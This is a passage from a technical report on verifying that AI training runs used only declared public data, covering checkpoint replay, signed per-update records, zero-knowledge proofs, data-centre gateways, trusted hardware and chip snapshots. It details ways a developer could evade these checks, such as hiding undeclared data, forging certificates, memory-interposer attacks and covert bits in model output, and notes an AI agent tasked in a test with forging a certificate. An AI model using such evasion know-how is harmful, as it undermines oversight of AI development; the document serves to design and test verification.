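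In a harder trial that is more relevant to undeclared data, the researchers mixed the honest gradient with one from a secret batch designed to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They made the secret part as strong as each verification method would allow. Under the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, the manipulation succeeded for 86% of the targets on Qwen3-4B, a language model. The table shows the success rate against a test based on the distance between weights.

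| Steps in each replayed stretch | BERT (language) | Qwen3-4B (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The manipulation never succeeded against the gradient test, even with 2,000 steps per stretch. The weight test did badly partly because its tolerance had to cover differences among ten types of chip. A verifier with the developer's own type of chip could set a much lower tolerance. Still, the results suggest that weight distances are a poor choice for long stretches on mixed hardware.

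Longer stretches require fewer checkpoints. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps, lengthening each stretch from 1 step to 2,000 reduced storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. With five independent checkers and 5% of the stretches selected for checking, the whole system added 14.3% to the cost of training. That figure is for a run that changed only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Su and colleagues caution that the limits may stop working after major changes to the model, the training method or the hardware. A regulator would have to set them again for training a protein model from scratch.

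### No tests on protein or weather models

None of these experiments used a protein or weather model. The closest is one of the three models in *SciCheck*, which was trained for 25 epochs to recognise signals in HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. It had at most about 500,000 weights. Replay rejected every run in which the researchers had falsified some of the labels, but the researchers did not test adding undeclared data.

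The number of epochs is an important difference. At 300 amino acids per sequence, UniRef50 has about 18 billion amino acids, so the 15-billion-weight protein model would go through it about 180 times. Each sequence would come up again every five or six stretches. By the later epochs, the model would have seen every declared sequence so many times that M might not visibly rise after one more pass. Choi and colleagues still found the rise in a GPT-2 run with more than one epoch, but that run had only two.

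Weather models could pose a further problem, because the atmosphere at noon closely resembles the atmosphere at six that morning. Training on one weather map may improve the model's predictions for maps from nearby times almost as much as for the map itself. The verifier would then struggle to tell which maps the model had just trained on.

Replay does not depend on memorisation, so repeated data should not weaken it. The size of the reproduction error is an open question. Pazienza's experiments with AlphaFold 3 used a finished model and did not measure errors in training.

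A regulator could answer much of this by training a protein model with 100 million weights on UniRef50 for 50 epochs, adding a known amount of English text to one stretch of the run, and replaying that stretch on several types of chip. The training would take only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on sixteen H100 chips.

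## Certificates and proofs that cover every training step

A verifier that replays 30 of 1,000 stretches learns little about what happened inside the other 970. More checkpoints would help, but the full state of a large model takes up too much space to save after every update. Suppose the protein model's run makes one million updates. Its weights and running averages take up 180 gigabytes, so saving them after every update would require 180 petabytes, compared with 180 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints.

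Researchers have tried two ways to cover every update without storing so much. In one, a program records a short fingerprint of the weights after each update and immediately reruns a random selection of the updates. In the other, the developer produces a mathematical proof that it computed the updates correctly.

### Why single updates are better to check than long stretches

Suppose the verifier can afford to recompute 1% of the run, and the developer has used undeclared data in 300 consecutive updates, all within one stretch. At 3.3 million tokens per batch, that is about a billion tokens. Replaying 10 of the 1,000 stretches has a 1% chance of including the right one. If the verifier instead reruns each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one false update is

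1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

for the same amount of computation. A single false update still has only a 1% chance of being caught. If the verifier checks 10% of updates, 29 false ones are enough for a 95% chance of detection.

Rerunning an update requires the exact weights and running averages from just before it. When checkpoints are widely spaced, these are lost soon after the update, so the rerun has to happen during training, while they are still in memory.

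### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma built their system, Training Witnesses, to do this. An attestation program runs beside the training code on the developer's machine and adds a record to a chain for every update:

1. Before the update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the running averages and a hash of the batch.
2. The training code computes the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and averages.
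3. The program derives a pseudo-random number from the chain so far, including the new fingerprints. This number selects about 1% of updates for a check.
4. If the number selects the update, the program reruns it with the declared training function and compares the results.
5. The program signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

The developer must commit to each update's result before anyone knows whether the program will check it. Each update must start from the state the previous one produced. At the end, the verifier computes the finished model's fingerprint and looks for it in the chain. The rerun uses the same chips moments later, so it can reproduce the update exactly, and the check needs no allowance for differences between chips.

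Hashing every weight after every update would be slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix W by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns:

r = WQ.

The program then hashes r. For example, if each row of W has 4,096 weights and Q has 41 columns, the program reduces each row to 41 numbers. Many different rows give the same 41 numbers, but Liu and Sharma prove that any two of them must differ in at least 42 places. A developer that changed 41 or fewer weights in a row would therefore change the fingerprint.

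### Overheads and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. For the largest model, split between two graphics chips, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At the same ratio, the protein run would take almost 36 weeks instead of 30, though the protein model is more than seven times larger than the largest model they tested.

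Liu and Sharma also replaced, added and removed training sequences. Checking 1% of updates almost always caught changes as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched the theoretical ones. However, Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for random checks to catch.

In another test, they tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responded to chosen text without changing its fingerprint. They could detect every altered model they report from its fingerprint, even when they restricted the changes to directions that the projection should ignore.

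### Where the certificate could fail

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. When the program reruns an update, it compares all the running averages, but it compares the weights only through their fingerprint and one weight chosen at random. Ordinary training on undeclared data would usually change the averages, which the check would detect. A direct change to the weights that left the fingerprint intact might go undetected even when the program checked that update. Comparing all the new weights, which the rerun has already produced, would close this gap and probably require only modest extra computation.

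A second weakness is that detection rates depend on the number of false records, regardless of how much undeclared data each one conceals. As with Berghoff's stretches, a developer could in principle hide a long period of training behind one false record, with only a 1% chance of that record being checked. To prevent this, the program could record how long each update took and how far the weights moved, and always rerun the outliers.

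The attestation program requires the most trust. It holds the signing keys, chooses which updates to check and runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect it with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner cannot extract the keys or change what it does. They describe this protection as an engineering assumption. To test it, they gave the software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and told it to forge a certificate. The agent failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and a government trying to evade a treaty could put in far more effort.

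The verifier could choose which updates to check instead of relying on the program. After receiving each record, it would decide at random whether the developer had to save the preceding state for a later replay in a trusted cluster. Each record would need a hash of the full state, as in OPEN-1B, because the projection does not determine every weight. Saving 1,000 states would take the same 180 terabytes as the original checkpoints but would reduce the check rate to 0.1%. At that rate, the verifier would have a 26% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 3,000.

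The system would also need a rule for restarts. It counts an abandoned run as a failure, so that a developer cannot keep starting new runs until it cheats without being caught. But a 30-week run will almost certainly crash at some point, so a regulator would have to let the developer resume from the last signed record.

### Matching the batches to the public dataset

The verifier can rebuild each batch of about 11,000 sequences from the seed and its own copy of UniRef50, then compare the batch's hash with the record. It doesn't need to rerun any training.

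This requires one change to Training Witnesses. Its secure batch hashes include a secret available only to the attestation program, so outsiders cannot recompute them. Since UniRef50 is public, the program could add a plain SHA-256 hash of each batch without revealing confidential data.

A million such hashes take up 32 megabytes. At one byte per amino acid, the batches total 3.3 terabytes, which one processor can hash in under two hours at 500 megabytes a second. The verifier can therefore check every batch and use random sampling only to check whether those batches produced the weights, which takes much more computation.

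A verifier without the dataset could ask for membership proofs instead, but these would total about 9 megabytes per batch, or 9 terabytes for the run. Downloading UniRef50's 18 gigabytes of sequences is much easier.

Training Witnesses also lets outsiders ask whether a particular passage was in the training data. For every window of L consecutive tokens, the program records

h = (d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L) mod p,

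where d₁ to d_L are the tokens written as numbers, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. To check a passage, the verifier computes the same value for it and searches the certificate. A match indicates that the passage was included, and the absence of a match indicates that it was excluded. Liu and Sharma developed these queries partly to catch developers that train on the questions later used to test their models.

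The queries are less useful for the exemption because a regulator that wanted to know whether the run included a certain viral protein could search UniRef50 directly. The method also finds only exact matches, and the program would have to hash protein sequences before masking them.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the protein model, the statement would be that the declared algorithm, applied to the dataset with UniRef50's root, produced the weights with a given commitment. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, sets three requirements. An honest developer must be able to produce a valid proof. Producing one must require knowing a dataset and a model that fit the statement. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model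 beyond the commitments.

If such a proof covered every update from the declared starting weights to the finished model, undeclared data could not have contributed to the declared updates. The verifier would not need to sample updates, trust a program on the developer's machine or see the weights. But it would still have to compare the dataset root in the proof with the archive's.

The training method is harder to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that most proofs of training reveal the method, because the program that checks the proof effectively contains the method.

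To build a proof, the developer rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. It commits to all the intermediate values and then answers random challenges about them. Much of the saving comes from checking results without recomputing them. For example, suppose the developer claims that C is the product of matrices A and B. The verifier can pick a random vector v and test whether

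A(Bv) = Cv.

If C is wrong, it will almost certainly fail this test. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications, while the test takes about 800 million. Proof systems use related but more elaborate methods. For functions that are hard to write as equations, they use tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

These shortcuts need exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, chips round the two sides of the equation differently, so an honestly computed result could fail the test. Most systems therefore use scaled whole numbers instead. If the developer trained with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the proof would describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model.

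Producing the proof takes the most computing resources. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model required allocating graphics memory layer by layer, for a total of about 2.9 terabytes.

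### Progress since 2023

The first practical systems, from 2023, proved the training of very simple models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran one of these systems, by Sanjam Garg and others, on a model with about 1,000 weights. Committing to the model took about an hour, and producing the proof took ten minutes.

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Earlier systems for deep learning had covered only running finished models. zkDL combines proofs for different layers and training steps, so the developer does not have to work through them strictly in sequence. Liu and Sharma cite a time of less than a second per update for 10 million weights.

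Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves that a committed model came from repeated updates on a committed dataset. The developer doesn't need to fix the number of updates in advance, and the proof stays small. In the published test, each update of an image model with 10.1 million weights took about 15 minutes to prove, but checking the proof took 130 milliseconds.

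ZKAudit, from the same year, adds a second stage. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer first proves that the committed data led to the committed weights. Auditors can then request proofs of other facts about the data or the weights. Proving one update of a model with 3.5 million weights took 328 seconds.

Later systems handled much larger models by proving only fine-tuning. VeriLoRA keeps the original weights fixed and proves changes to small added matrices. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. If the same ratio held for the protein run, proving every update in 30 weeks would take about 16,000 graphics chips, compared with 16 for the training. The real ratio could be quite different, because the protein run changes all the weights.

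*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closest to providing the proof the exemption requires. The system commits to the data sources and preprocessing in a Merkle tree, and proves that the program selected each batch by a declared rule. In its public mode, anyone can reproduce the selection. The system combines the proofs of individual steps into a certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

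Proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, and the simplified arithmetic made the models' predictions slightly worse. Xia and colleagues could not find a reported model size, so it is hard to judge how the method would scale. Like VeriLoRA, the method starts from an existing model, and someone would still have to verify how the developer trained that model.

### Proofs about the finished model

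Some systems avoid the work of proving every update, but their proofs establish less about the training data. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues call a proof of training, proves only how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses some sequences. The developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights.

Liang and colleagues estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They got these figures by adding up benchmarks of the main operations and did not time a complete proof. A regulator could use such a test to check whether an exempt protein model had an unexpected ability to predict computer code. But it would have to choose the right test sequences, and a low score would not show that the training data contained no code.

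*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close a model is to the best possible solution for the committed data. This could work well for simple models with a single best solution. A large protein model has many good solutions, so a good fit to UniRef50 would not rule out other training data.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim to link a fine-tuned language model to a dataset signed by a trusted authority, such as a hospital. The developer calculates the change in each layer's weights, ΔW, and combines it with a vector v derived partly from the signed dataset record:

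B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + … + ΔWₙvₙ.

It then proves that the signature is genuine, that it calculated B correctly and that ΔW is the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. But a developer could obtain the signed record, produce ΔW by training on other data and still satisfy the equations. The equations therefore establish only that the developer holds both the dataset and the model, although Namazi and colleagues state that their proof ties the two together. Even a sound version would show that the dataset had influenced the model, but not that the developer had used no other data.

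### A proposal for much larger runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The design records every update but proves only a random sample of them. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training method. During training, the chips commit to six intermediate results per layer at every update, and devices on the network hash the messages between machines.

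The developer first proves one complete update on dataset records that the verifier chose at random. Later, the verifier picks parts of other updates. The developer reruns these on ordinary chips and proves that a sample of the resulting numbers is correct. If the sample includes 4,605 numbers from each result, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of that result's numbers is about 1 in 10²⁰. The proof reproduces the chip's floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, so the developer would not have to train with simplified numbers.

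To find undeclared data, the verifier asks the developer to reveal random inputs and checks whether they belong to the committed dataset. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q such checks will detect this with probability

1 − α⁻Q.

Seven checks give a 99% chance of detection if the developer doubled the data, and 49 are enough if it added 10%. If it added 0.1%, or 3.3 billion tokens in the protein run, the verifier would need about 4,600. The network devices also count the exchanges between machines, which makes it harder to hide many extra updates behind a single record. They cannot monitor traffic within a machine, so this would not help with a run that fits on one machine.

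Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Proving one complete update would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics chips and cost $14,000. A mixture of small and large checks would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. They measured an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for making training exactly repeatable on a 7-billion-weight model, but most of the other figures are calculations.

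They expect a deployable demonstration to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change each weight. Nobody has yet proved this in a chip's own floating-point arithmetic, even for a complete language model with one million weights. They acknowledge that failing to solve this problem would force them to redesign the system.

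### Choosing a method for public data

The table compares the main methods. Costs come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed.

| Method | What it establishes | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random stretches | The declared batches produced the weights in those stretches | The cluster used for replay | About 3% of training for 30 of 1,000 stretches, plus checkpoint storage | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
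| Training Witnesses | A record of every update, with about 1% rerun | The attestation program on the developer's machine | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion |
| Kaizen | Every update used the committed data | The cryptography | About 15 minutes per update | 10.1 million |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every fine-tuning update used the committed data | The cryptography and the original model | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update | Not reported |
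| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step was computed correctly | The cryptography and the original model | 122–249 seconds per step | 13 billion |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen sequences | The cryptography | 41–131 seconds per audit | 13 billion, from benchmarks of separate operations |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random parts of the recorded updates were correct | The cryptography and the network devices | An estimated 2–10% of training | No complete test |

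Much of the work on zero-knowledge proofs aims to keep the training data secret, which is unnecessary for public datasets like UniRef50 or ERA5. The developer may still want to hide the weights and parts of the code, but a trusted cluster can do that without requiring a thousand times more computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, similarly proposes, tentatively, starting with rechecks of random samples at sites cut off from outside networks. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

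For the protein model, the best option now is probably to combine a signed record of every update with replay in a trusted cluster. The verifier would match all the batch hashes to UniRef50, choose random updates during the run, and rerun them later on its own chips. A domestic regulator might accept the attestation program instead, since it allows more checks and needs less storage.

Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful if a developer refused to let its weights enter a shared cluster, or if many countries wanted to check the same run. Each country could check the proof on its own computers without sending inspectors or seeing the model. No existing system can produce such a proof for a run of this size.

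## Accounting for starting weights, code and other inputs

Replay, training certificates and zero-knowledge proofs test whether the declared batches and code, applied to the declared starting weights, produced the final model. A developer could therefore commit to the correct copy of UniRef50, pass all of these tests and still add undeclared information to the model through the starting weights or the code. The verifier also needs to know whether the model in use is the one it certified, and what else the developer's chips were doing.

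### Starting weights

The protein model's 15 billion starting weights take up 60 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than three times the size of all the sequences in UniRef50. A partly trained model passed off as random could therefore bring in a great deal of outside information. As Shavit describes the original proof-of-learning scheme, the verifier only checks that the starting weights look random.

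Regenerating the starting weights is a much stronger test. The verifier feeds the run's seed into the public generator, applies the declared scaling for each layer, and compares the result's hash with that of the first checkpoint. This takes very little computation. The checkpoint also contains 120 gigabytes of running averages, which most programs set to zero at the start, so the verifier should check those too.

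Both sides need exactly the same starting weights, down to the bit. Many programs draw these weights from a normal distribution using logarithms and cosines, which mathematics libraries may round differently. The declaration should name the library or specify a uniform distribution, which needs only simple arithmetic. Allowing small differences could also let someone hide data in the weights. In a model with 15 billion weights, one free byte per weight would leave room for 15 gigabytes.

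Shavit proposed the seed rule partly to stop developers from presenting one long run as several short ones. A developer could otherwise divide the protein run into just over 30 pieces, each below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Under the seed rule, the verifier could regenerate the starting weights of only the first piece.

### Pretrained starting models

An honest developer may want to continue training an existing protein model on a newer release of UniRef50. No seed will reproduce that model's weights, so the verifier needs a certificate for the run that produced them. The hash of that run's final weights must equal the hash of the new run's starting weights. If the earlier run also began with an existing model, the chain of certificates must continue back to a run that began from a seed. The regulator should add up the computation used in all of these runs.

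Few existing models have such a history. The regulator could accept some older ones by hash, as with AlphaFold2's weights. But it should be stricter with starting models than with models that only supply predicted structures, because the new model begins with everything encoded in the starting model's weights.

A run can also use pretrained models as components. For example, a structure predictor may use a separate protein language model to process its input sequences. The declaration has to list every weights file the program loads, and each file needs its own certificate or an exception.

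### Code, settings and lookup tables

As with the preparation software, the developer should log hashes of the training program, its settings and its environment before the run. The verifier can then confirm that it has the same program, but not that the program is harmless. A replay can't confirm that either, because it runs the developer's own code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a program that copies finished weights out of its data files instead of learning anything, and a replay would reproduce that copying exactly.

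The report's main remedy is to make the developer divide the program into functions with narrow jobs:

gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Bᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The first function calculates the loss L from the weights Wᵢ and the batch Bᵢ. The second calculates the gradient gᵢ, and the third, u, turns the gradients so far into an update. The update function never receives the data, and the report suggests limiting it to 10,000 characters of code. The verifier runs each function in isolation and replaces the gradient calculation with its own, which should give nearly the same answer. It can then concentrate on reading the loss function, where a developer would have the most freedom to hide something.

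Code written to be readable may be slow, so the developer could also submit a faster version and show that the two give closely matching results. The verifier would use the fast version for exact replay and the readable one to understand what the program does.

A whole software environment may contain several gigabytes of operating system and libraries, which is too much for anyone to read. The verifier could instead build the environment from public packages and read only what the developer added. Both the additions and the settings need size limits. A formula for the learning rate fits on one line, but a list with a separate value for each of a million updates would take 4 megabytes. The table that turns amino acids into numbers needs only a few dozen entries. A vocabulary of 200,000 English word fragments would have no obvious purpose in a protein model.

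Some outside inputs add too little information to matter. If a developer uses undeclared data to test all 1,000 checkpoints from a training run and releases the best one, the choice adds at most log₂ 1,000 (about 10) bits of information from that data. A regulator could allow this if the developer reports which checkpoint it chose.

### From the certified weights to the released model

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, which it identifies by hash. If the developer publishes the model, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. Even one further update on other data would change the hash.

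Even harmless changes to the weights change their hash. For example, developers often round the weights to fewer bits before release so that the model needs less memory. The developer should then declare the conversion program, so that the verifier can run it on the certified weights and hash the result. Some conversion methods use sample data to decide how to round, so the developer should declare those data too.

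A matching hash can also be misleading. Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training small additional matrices, called an adapter, which they can store in a separate file. The main file would still match its certificate even though the combined model had learned from other data. The verifier therefore has to check every file that the running system loads.

Many developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. In that case the verifier can record a random sample of questions and answers, then rerun the questions on the certified weights in a trusted cluster. According to MIRI's summary, a 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya found that the auditor can reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator records details of its hardware and software setup. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists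 a broader requirement that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. A fine-tuned version of the protein model would then need its own declaration.

Other people can still download a published protein model and train it on other data. The hash only shows that their version is no longer the certified one.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves the data centre

The checks above cover the files that the developer declares. A verifier could also monitor what reaches the machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. They presented the design at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to MIRI. The gateway works as follows:

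1. It overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers that the two sides generate together.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the verifier receives.

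The verifier later picks some of the hashes. For each one, the owner must give the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks that the output has the same hash. Because the splitters contain no electronics, neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

The owner has to keep all the data that the verifier might ask for. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips running a chatbot. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

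The design depends on the gateway being the only way in or out, so someone has to guard the site against radio links, signals in the power lines and similar channels. The design also works best if the facility can reproduce the chatbot's answers exactly. With current methods for checking answers that are not reproduced exactly, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output. At 200,000 chips, this is about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model secretly in less than three days. The gateway does not stop secret computation inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built and tested a complete device.

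Cankaya and colleagues also place no limit on hidden information coming in. Their design is mainly for chatbots, and nobody can list in advance what users will type. But in a training run on public data, the verifier knows nearly everything that should arrive. They do not make this argument, but it follows from their design. If the verifier divides the 18 gigabytes of UniRef50 into one-megabyte blocks, it can calculate all 18,000 hashes beforehand and store them in 576 kilobytes. It can then compare every incoming hash with this list and detect an unlisted block immediately, without any challenge or replay.

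The paper's discussion of privacy supports this inference. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a verifier could hash likely chatbot answers in advance and recognise them in the traffic, so they recommend hashing longer passages to make this impractical. With UniRef50, however, the verifier is meant to recognise the data.

The comparison works only if the blocks arrive with the same boundaries and bytes as on the list, so the gateway must receive them unencrypted and without timestamps. Engineers' commands will never match a list, so they need a separate log and a strict size limit. Even one megabyte a day would add up to 210 megabytes over a 30-week run. It may be simpler for the verifier to deliver UniRef50 on a drive and keep the incoming data link closed.

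Outgoing traffic should also be easier to control for a training run than for a chatbot, since no customers are waiting for answers. The main output is the final model, whose hash the verifier can compare with the certified one.

However, the gateway cannot detect data already on the site's drives when monitoring began, so the verifier would have to inspect or erase the drives first. For the machines' working memory, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending in enough random data to nearly fill it and then asking for the data back. A machine that returns all of it had little room to store anything else.

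### Trusted hardware

The gateway can show that UniRef50 entered the building, but not which program read it. Some processors can provide evidence of which program did, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software that starts there and signs a report with a key tied to the hardware. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

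*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 to attest the training of language models. Each attestation report contains hashes of the dataset, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights. For fine-tuning, it also contains a hash of the starting model, so a series of reports can document a model's whole history.

A dataset that fits in protected memory needs hashing only once, when the program loads it. UniRef50 would fit easily in the 128 gigabytes of the test machine. A large weather dataset has to stay on ordinary drives, where the owner could alter a record between the check and its use. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it, and multiplies the hashes together:

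M = h(d₁ | 1) × h(d₂ | 2) × … × h(dₙ | n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i and q is a large prime. The result is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, so the method works with shuffled data. Including the position reveals whether the drive returned a different record from the one the program requested. With a public dataset, the verifier can calculate M from its own copy. If the run makes ten full passes through the data, the reported value should be M¹⁰ mod q.

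The table gives the cost of this and related methods. The comparisons differ, so the percentages do not rank the systems.

| Test | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues: GPT-2, data in memory | The same protected machine without the hashing | 0.014% |
| The same, data on a drive | The same protected machine without the hashing | 5.61% |
| Models of 41 and 43 billion weights on eight Nvidia B200 chips | The same machine with protection off | 10–13% |
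| Language models on untrusted chips, with a trusted processor checking samples | The same type of training without checks | 4.4–14.9% |

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the B200 figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and attribute the extra time to encrypting traffic between chips. They used one machine and did not test whether the protection holds. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. The protein run uses sixteen chips, which would normally occupy two machines, so it goes beyond both tests. Other systems take similar approaches. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes software that measures AI programs while they run, and *Atlas* (2025) cites fine-tuning experiments in which protection added less than 10%.

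Many older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, have no TEE. For these, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last system in the table, which keeps the weights and random choices in a trusted central processor, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics chips and recomputes a random sample of the results. The system was developed for a form of private training that limits each example's influence, which also limits the damage from a few false results. Training a protein model normally has no such limit, so the same sampling rate would give weaker protection.

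The biggest problem for the exemption is that the developer owns the machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone places a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. On some Intel systems, the attacker can extract the signing key and forge attestation reports. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and instead proposes a certificate showing which organisation manages each machine, so that outsiders can reject reports from machines managed by unknown parties.

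This helps a customer who trusts a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a verifier if the organisation in question is the developer. A developer seeking the exemption could rent machines from an independent host, or let the verifier seal and guard the developer's own machines. If it does neither, attestation should only supplement replay.

### Separate, undeclared runs

The developer could train a chatbot on other chips while the protein model trains on UniRef50, and the protein model's certificate would still be true. No dataset commitment can rule this out, because the second run has no declaration to check.

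Shavit's proposal to have chips record hashes of the weights in their memory addresses this problem. The firmware takes a snapshot of the weights at random moments, so the developer cannot swap in false weights just beforehand. It saves the weights in the developer's storage, and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends a signed copy of the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. If an inspector finds a hash of a secret chatbot's weights, the developer cannot explain it with the transcript of the protein run.

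Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot every ten days per chip, on average. If n chips take part in a secret run for t days, the probability that at least one of them records it is

1 − e^(−0.1nt).

For a three-day run on sixteen chips, this probability is about 99%, so an inspector who read the snapshots from all sixteen chips would probably find the run. The snapshots would also help check the declared run, whose sixteen chips would record about 336 of them over 30 weeks, at times the developer could not choose.

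The scheme needs firmware that the owner can't replace, and physical inspections to look for tampering. The firmware also has to know where in memory the weights are. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to tell AI training from other heavy computation, such as his example of climate modelling. An organisation that trains weather models may well run conventional simulations on the same chips, and exempting those chips from snapshots would let it hide a secret training run on them.

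Power measurements could help cover such chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that compares the current a chip draws with recordings of declared work. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, its alarm was on 99.8% of the time. But hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so an alarm indicates that something undeclared is running but not what it is. The weather developer would have to declare its simulations too, or they would set off constant alarms.

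The verifier can also compare the work the chips could have done with the work the developer declared. If a site's chips could have performed 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 weeks and the protein run accounts for 3 × 10²³, half of the capacity is unexplained. The estimate is rough, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that chips may run at from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed.

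All these methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. According to MIRI's summary, a study by Robi Rahman found that developers could spread training over many sites, each too small to require monitoring, and still exceed every existing or proposed limit on computation. Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and setting up whistleblower programmes.
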